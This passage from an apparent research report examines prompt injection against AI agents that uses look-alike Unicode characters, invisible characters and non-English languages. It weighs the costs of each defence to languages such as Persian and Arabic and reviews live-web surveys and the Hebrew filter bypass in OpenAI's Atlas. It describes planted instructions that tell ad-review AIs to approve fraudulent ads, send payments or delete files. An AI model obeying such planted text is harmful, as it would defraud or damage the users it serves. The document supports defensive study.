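R(X) = S(x₁) ∩ S(x₂) ∩ … ∩ S(xₙ)

If R(X) is empty, the string mixes scripts. Digits and most punctuation belong to every script, and Japanese characters count as one writing system.

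| String | Scripts in common | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "scope" in Latin letters | Latin | Single script |
| "scope" with a Cyrillic "о" | None | Mixed scripts |
| "ѕсоре" in Cyrillic letters | Cyrillic | Single script |

The all-Cyrillic version passes this test, although the consortium considers it a likely attempt to deceive. A program could instead flag any word with a look-alike in another script, but Latin and Cyrillic share so many letter shapes that this would flag many legitimate words. Context helps, because a Cyrillic look-alike of "circle" is unremarkable in a web address with a Cyrillic ending but suspicious in one that ends in ".com".

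### Why the standard does not suit whole pages

The consortium wrote these tests for identifiers, such as web addresses and user names. A program can compare a new web address with a known bank's address, but it has no original to compare with a sentence in a product review.

Using the skeleton as a cleaned version of the text does not solve this, and the consortium warns against it. For example, the digit 1 becomes a lower-case "l", which would garble prices and dates. *Attacking Only Half the Data* found that the standard's full list reversed 98.0% of the look-alike substitutions, while a hand-picked table of 47 pairs reversed 61.8%. But the full list did not restore the detectors' performance, and it caused four of the nine detectors to misclassify more human writing as AI-generated. The small table caused no such increase, and detection recovered to at least 86% of its normal level.

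The full list covers about 6,565 characters, according to *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters* by the developer paultendo. Where the list and NFKC disagree, the result can depend on which one a program applies first.

Even the small table is suited only to mostly Latin text. On a Russian page, it would replace every Cyrillic "а" with a Latin "a", creating the kind of mixed-script words it was meant to fix. A multilingual system would need to identify each word's script before changing anything.

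### Readers who need these characters

Persian uses an invisible character called the zero-width non-joiner to keep two letters from connecting. The consortium gives an example in which the same Persian letters mean "a letter" with this character and "names of" without it. The Malayalam word for "eyewitness" also needs a non-joiner. In Sinhala, the name "Sri Lanka" needs the opposite character, a joiner, to display correctly.

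Removing invisible characters does less damage in Thai, Khmer and Burmese. These languages do not put spaces between words, and writers can use zero-width spaces to mark where a line may break. *Institutional Books* (2026), a project that prepares scanned books for computer analysis, removes these spaces because scanning software inserts them inconsistently. The letters stay the same, although line breaks may move.

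In Arabic and Hebrew text, the harm from deleting direction controls depends on who reads the result. A model reads characters in the order they are stored, so it loses little, but a person may see an English phrase or a number in the wrong place. Deletion also does not repair text stored in reverse, so "epocs" does not become "scope". Boucher and colleagues suggest rewriting the text in the order it appears on the screen. On an Arabic page, a program would have to do this only for the overridden passages, because reading the screen from left to right would reverse ordinary Arabic words.

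Many people also mix scripts without meaning to deceive. Japanese combines several scripts and often adds words in Latin letters, Russian pages contain foreign brand names, and some scientific terms contain Greek letters. The consortium's examples include "Toys-Я-Us" and "HλLF-LIFE". Checking only for mixed scripts within a single word avoids flagging a Russian sentence that contains an English name, but it would still flag these two examples.

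### Removing, flagging and displaying

| Measure | Protection | Cost to ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Remove invisible characters | Hidden messages never reach the model | Changes some words in Persian, Malayalam and Sinhala |
| Replace look-alikes | Restores most altered words | Can damage Cyrillic and Greek text |
| Flag suspicious characters | A person or a later check decides | False alarms where joiners and mixed scripts are normal |
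| Display them visibly | A reader can notice the change | Clutters text that needs them |

Some tools delete invisible characters. *enclawed* (2026), a security layer for AI assistants, removes direction controls and a set of zero-width characters that includes both joiners. This matters little for an assistant that reads only English, but it would erase the difference between the two Persian words.

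A more careful tool could keep joiners where they matter. The consortium's rules for identifiers allow them only in certain positions, such as between letters that would otherwise connect. English letters don't connect this way, so a joiner inside "scope" would break the rules. Graves likewise recommends targeting the patterns that carry hidden messages instead of whole classes of characters, and notes that emoji need joiners too.

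Flagging suspicious characters leaves the original text unchanged. *ResumeShield* (2026), a tool for AI systems that screen job applications, reports invisible format characters and words that mix Latin with another alphabet, then turns its findings into a risk score. A Persian résumé could produce such findings without containing an attack, so the threshold for action would need testing on honest applications in each language.

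*Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends comparing the original text with the cleaned text and raising an alarm if cleaning removed risky characters. This also guards against the mistake of filtering only a cleaned copy while the model receives the original, since an invisible message can be removed from the copy and still reach the model. The model should get the text that the filter checked, or the filter should check both versions.

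Displaying the characters suits programmers best. In *Some Vulnerabilities are Invisible*, Boucher and Anderson recommend that code editors mark direction controls and mixed-script look-alikes with symbols or warnings. An ordinary reader of Persian would see warnings inside correctly spelled words, because some Persian words contain invisible characters. An agent may also read a page that its user never opens, so nobody would see the marks.

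Boucher and colleagues also tested turning the text into an image and reading it back with optical character recognition (OCR), so that the program receives what a person would see. This stopped all the attacks that used invisible characters, direction controls or deletions, and most of those that used look-alikes. But it lowered the translation quality of unaltered text by 6.2%, because OCR sometimes misread it. The loss would probably be larger in scripts that OCR reads poorly, so uneven language support would again be a problem.

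Character checks can use one set of rules for text in many languages, but checks for instructions must be designed for each language. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) tested a scanner for text that shopping agents read. The scanner caught look-alike and zero-width characters, as well as attacks in six languages other than English. But two of its false alarms came from ordinary Hebrew shop policies, because it flagged Hebrew command forms as attacks.

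### What the makers of models and filters do

There is more published evidence about filters than about models. The share of injections with altered characters that got through Protect AI's filter fell from 77% in the first version to 20% in the second, released five months later. Hackett and colleagues notified the makers of the tested filters between February 2024 and April 2025, so current versions may do better than the ones in the table.

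Graves sent early results to Anthropic and OpenAI before publication. In his tests, at least one kind of invisible message reached models from each company, so neither company's developer service was removing all invisible characters at the time. Where compliance was near zero, the model may have been unable to decode the message, or the service may have removed it.

Graves considers filtering in the tokeniser the most robust defence, because the model would never receive the hidden text. Only the model's maker can build this filter into the model. Removing tag characters would break little beyond a few emoji, such as the Scottish flag. Joiners are harder to filter, because a tokeniser that dropped them would give the model the same input for the Persian for "a letter" and "names of".

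## Whether attackers use other languages in practice

Laboratory tests can show how well attacks in other languages work, but not how often attackers try them. In March and April 2026, three companies published the results of searching live websites for injected instructions. Only one reported instructions in languages other than English, and those were rare. Attackers may have little interest in other languages, or the searches may have looked mostly for instructions in English.

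### Methods found on live websites

Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, took its cases from telemetry, the data that security products send back to their maker. Its March 2026 article describes a fraudulent advertisement and 12 other cases in detail and gives percentages for the whole collection, but does not state how many cases the collection holds or how the detectors selected them. A share of 2.1% could therefore mean 2 cases out of 95 or 2,000 out of 95,000.

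The team sorted what it found into 22 techniques. Some are ways to deliver the instruction, such as hiding it in transparent text. The others, which the article calls jailbreak methods, are ways to word or encode it.

| Jailbreak method | Share |
|---|---|
| Social engineering | 85.2% |
| Code-like syntax that imitates a data format | 7.0% |
| Multilingual instructions | 2.1% |
| Splitting the instruction into pieces | 1.8% |
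| Garbled text | 1.8% |
| All others, including look-alike characters, invisible characters and encodings | about 2% |

The last row is the remainder, because the article gives no separate figure for look-alike characters. Social engineering here means making an instruction seem legitimate or urgent, for example by presenting it as a security update or an approved test. All 12 other cases used it.

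Many of the attempts had no serious aim. One page contained an instruction for AI readers to print the word "cabbage" five million times. The most common goal, at 28.6% of attempts, was to make the agent produce something irrelevant, while 14.2% were attempts to destroy data.

The article's only detailed example of multilingual instructions is the fraudulent advertisement for "military glasses" at a fake discount. The attackers hid text on the page instructing AI systems that review advertisements to approve this one. The page contained 24 injection attempts, and the attackers had labelled their methods in the code. Some used look-alike or invisible characters, and one repeated the command in several languages, including French, Chinese, Russian and Hebrew. The attackers seem to have tried every method they knew. Nothing suggests that they picked a language because a particular safeguard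 handled it badly.

It is unclear whether the percentages count pages or attempts. If they count attempts, a few pages like this one could account for most of the rarer methods.

Palo Alto Networks defines the method behind the 2.1% as repeating a command in several languages, so that another version may work if a filter blocks the English one. An instruction written only in Portuguese, on a Portuguese page, would not fit that definition, so the 2.1% is not the share of all instructions written in languages other than English. If the team counted such cases under social engineering, that share is higher.

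### Searches that start from English phrases

Google published a larger search in April 2026. It used Common Crawl, the web archive by which Deng and colleagues ranked languages, which adds a snapshot of 2 to 3 billion pages each month. The search had three steps:

1. A program looked for phrases that are typical of prompt injections.
2. Google's model Gemini judged what the suspicious text was for, and whether it belonged to the page or looked out of place.
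3. People checked the results.

The last two steps were necessary because most of the matches were harmless. Research papers and security blogs quote injected instructions to explain them. The Palo Alto Networks article opens with a notice telling AI agents not to follow the commands it discusses, so a simple search for text addressed to AI would probably flag it.

Most of the real injections were pranks, requests about how to summarise a page, attempts to promote a business, or attempts to keep AI agents away. A few tried to steal data, and some tried to delete files. Google found little sophistication in the injections and concluded that individual website owners had written most of them as experiments or pranks.

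The other April survey, Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, comes from the security company Forcepoint. It describes injections on ten live sites, intended for purposes that include payment fraud, theft of access keys and deletion of files. It lists the four phrases that triggered the detections, all in English. Two are commands to disregard earlier instructions, and two are addressed directly to language models. The search would have detected an instruction in Korean only if one of these phrases appeared in or near it.

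The same probably holds for Google. The phrases it gives as examples are in English, but it does not publish the full list. It also describes Common Crawl as an archive of the English-speaking web, although the archive covers many languages. Korean pages were therefore available to the search, but a program looking for English phrases would have missed a Korean instruction. Gemini can read Korean, but it received only the pages the program had selected. Google acknowledges that its method might miss uncommon phrases but does not mention other languages.

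The two April searches could still find English instructions on pages in other languages, so they are better evidence about the language of the injected instructions than about the language of the pages where attackers plant them.

### What the counts show about frequency

Suppose the web contains 1,200 injected instructions, and searching mainly for English phrases finds most of the English ones but few of the others. The numbers below are invented.

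| | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions on the web | 1,000 | 200 |
| Share that the search finds | 60% | 5% |
| Instructions found | 600 | 10 |

Other languages account for 1.6% of the attacks the search finds (10 of 610) but 16.7% of the attacks that exist (200 of 1,200). A low count is therefore weak evidence that attackers avoid other languages, unless the researchers know how well their search works in each language.

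They could measure this by adding known instructions in several languages to a copy of the archive and calculating the share that the search finds in each language. Dividing the number of real cases found in a language by that language's detection rate would give a better estimate. In the example, 10 divided by 0.05 gives the 200. But if the search finds no real cases in a language, the estimate is zero however many exist, so the phrase list would also need translating.

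Checking a random sample of pages would avoid the need for phrase lists, but injected instructions are probably too rare to find this way. If one page in a million contained them, a snapshot of 2.5 billion pages would include 2,500 such pages, but a random sample of 100,000 would most likely include none.

Another option is to look for text that a page hides from human readers, which works in any language. But this would miss a large share of attacks. Visible text was the most common delivery method in Palo Alto Networks' collection, at 37.8%. The search would also produce false alarms, because ordinary pages hide text for menus and screen readers.

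Trends are hard to interpret for similar reasons. Google repeated its search on several snapshots and found that malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It does not give the underlying numbers, so the rise could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. It also does not say whether it corrected for the size of the snapshots, which can differ by hundreds of millions of pages. Even if the figure is reliable, it covers only attacks that use the phrases Google searched for. If attackers switched from English to other languages, the count would fall even if the number of attacks stayed the same.

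The surveys by Palo Alto Networks and Sewani both list a site with a hidden instruction to send $5,000 through PayPal, so adding their cases together would count the site twice.

### Whether attackers have a reason to translate

The low share of other languages may also be real. In *Hidden in Memory*, English instructions worked about as well in documents in 20 other languages as in English ones, at least against models without a defence, so someone who wants to reach agents that read Korean pages may see no need to write in Korean. A prankster who copies a well-known English phrase has even less reason to translate it.

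Similar injected text appears on several sites, which Sewani takes as evidence of shared tools and better organisation. But website owners who copied the same public example would produce the same pattern. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares the two April reports and notes that neither team found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

As English filters improve, attackers who fail in English could have more reason to try something else. Google expects attacks to grow in number and sophistication soon, because agents can now do more for an attacker and AI tools make attacks easier to prepare. It does not predict which techniques will spread, but a low share of foreign-language attacks among today's pranks is a poor guide to what determined attackers will do.

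### Hebrew instructions in Atlas

Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas*, published in August 2026, reports that instructions in Hebrew got past an English-tuned filter in OpenAI's Atlas browser. The finding is more direct evidence about a commercial product than the website surveys provide, because the researchers saw how the agent responded.

The Zenity Labs demonstration is weaker evidence about language. Zenity Labs also changed other features of the attack and gives no success rates, so readers cannot tell how much the Hebrew contributed. The description of the filter as tuned for English also appears to be inferred from which texts the filter stopped.

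The company behind the research sells security for AI agents, so it gains when customers worry about such attacks, which makes independent replication more valuable. CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* reports that the company announced $125 million in new funding in the same week. But the findings did not depend on the company's word alone, because it had sent them to OpenAI on 11 January 2026. OpenAI acknowledged the report on 17 February and described prompt injection as a meaningful risk for agents, though the quoted reply does not mention Hebrew.

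SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* describes the findings as unpatched in August, while Antipov reports that OpenAI confirmed it had later strengthened Atlas and applied the same measures to browsing in the ChatGPT app. Both can be true, since better defences may stop many attacks without removing the weakness. Zenity Labs argues that no single patch could remove it, because an agent has to read pages and act on them to be useful. None of these accounts reports whether the same Hebrew instructions would still work.

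OpenAI had updated the agent's training and safeguards in December 2025, a few weeks before it received the report. Zenity Labs does not state which version it tested, so it is unclear whether the attack got past the older defences or the improved ones.

OpenAI later withdrew Atlas, but there is no sign that the Hebrew attack was the reason. *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (Stan, 2026) reported on 10 July that the company planned to end the product on 9 August. The report came almost four weeks before the public demonstration, although OpenAI had known of the findings since January. OpenAI said it was closing Atlas to merge its separate products into one desktop app. The new app has a built-in browser that can visit sites and log into accounts, so a filter that handles Hebrew poorly would matter there too.

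### Attempts seen and harm confirmed

None of the three website surveys documents an agent obeying a planted instruction and harming a real user. Palo Alto Networks knows of no confirmed success against a working ad-review system, and Google considers its example of an instruction to delete files unlikely to succeed. Sewani writes that all his cases end with the agent carrying out an action, but his evidence is the pages' code.

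Some agents may still have obeyed the instructions. A search of websites shows what their owners wrote but not what visiting agents did. Developers could look for successful attacks in their agents' logs, and payment companies could look for transfers to the accounts named in the instructions. To learn whether language made a difference, they would also have to record the language of each instruction, including those that failed.

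In the Atlas case, an agent did obey, but researchers had set up the attack themselves to test the product. Incident databases can blur the difference between such demonstrations and real attacks. OECD's *Critical Security Flaws in AI-Powered Browsers Enable Zero-Click Attacks and Data Breaches* (2026), an entry in the organisation's monitor of AI incidents, calls the attack a proof of concept but classifies it as harm that has already occurred, because the agent sent messages to WhatsApp contacts. An AI system wrote the classification, and the OECD warns that entries do not represent its official views. Someone counting incidents from the database could still record the Hebrew attack as a case with real victims.

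The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reports a more recent demonstration, from November 2026, in which researchers got around the optional setting meant to keep ChatGPT from leaking data. They used a software flaw in how ChatGPT previews web code, which has since been patched. Such a flaw can weaken a hard limit against attacks in every language, including English.
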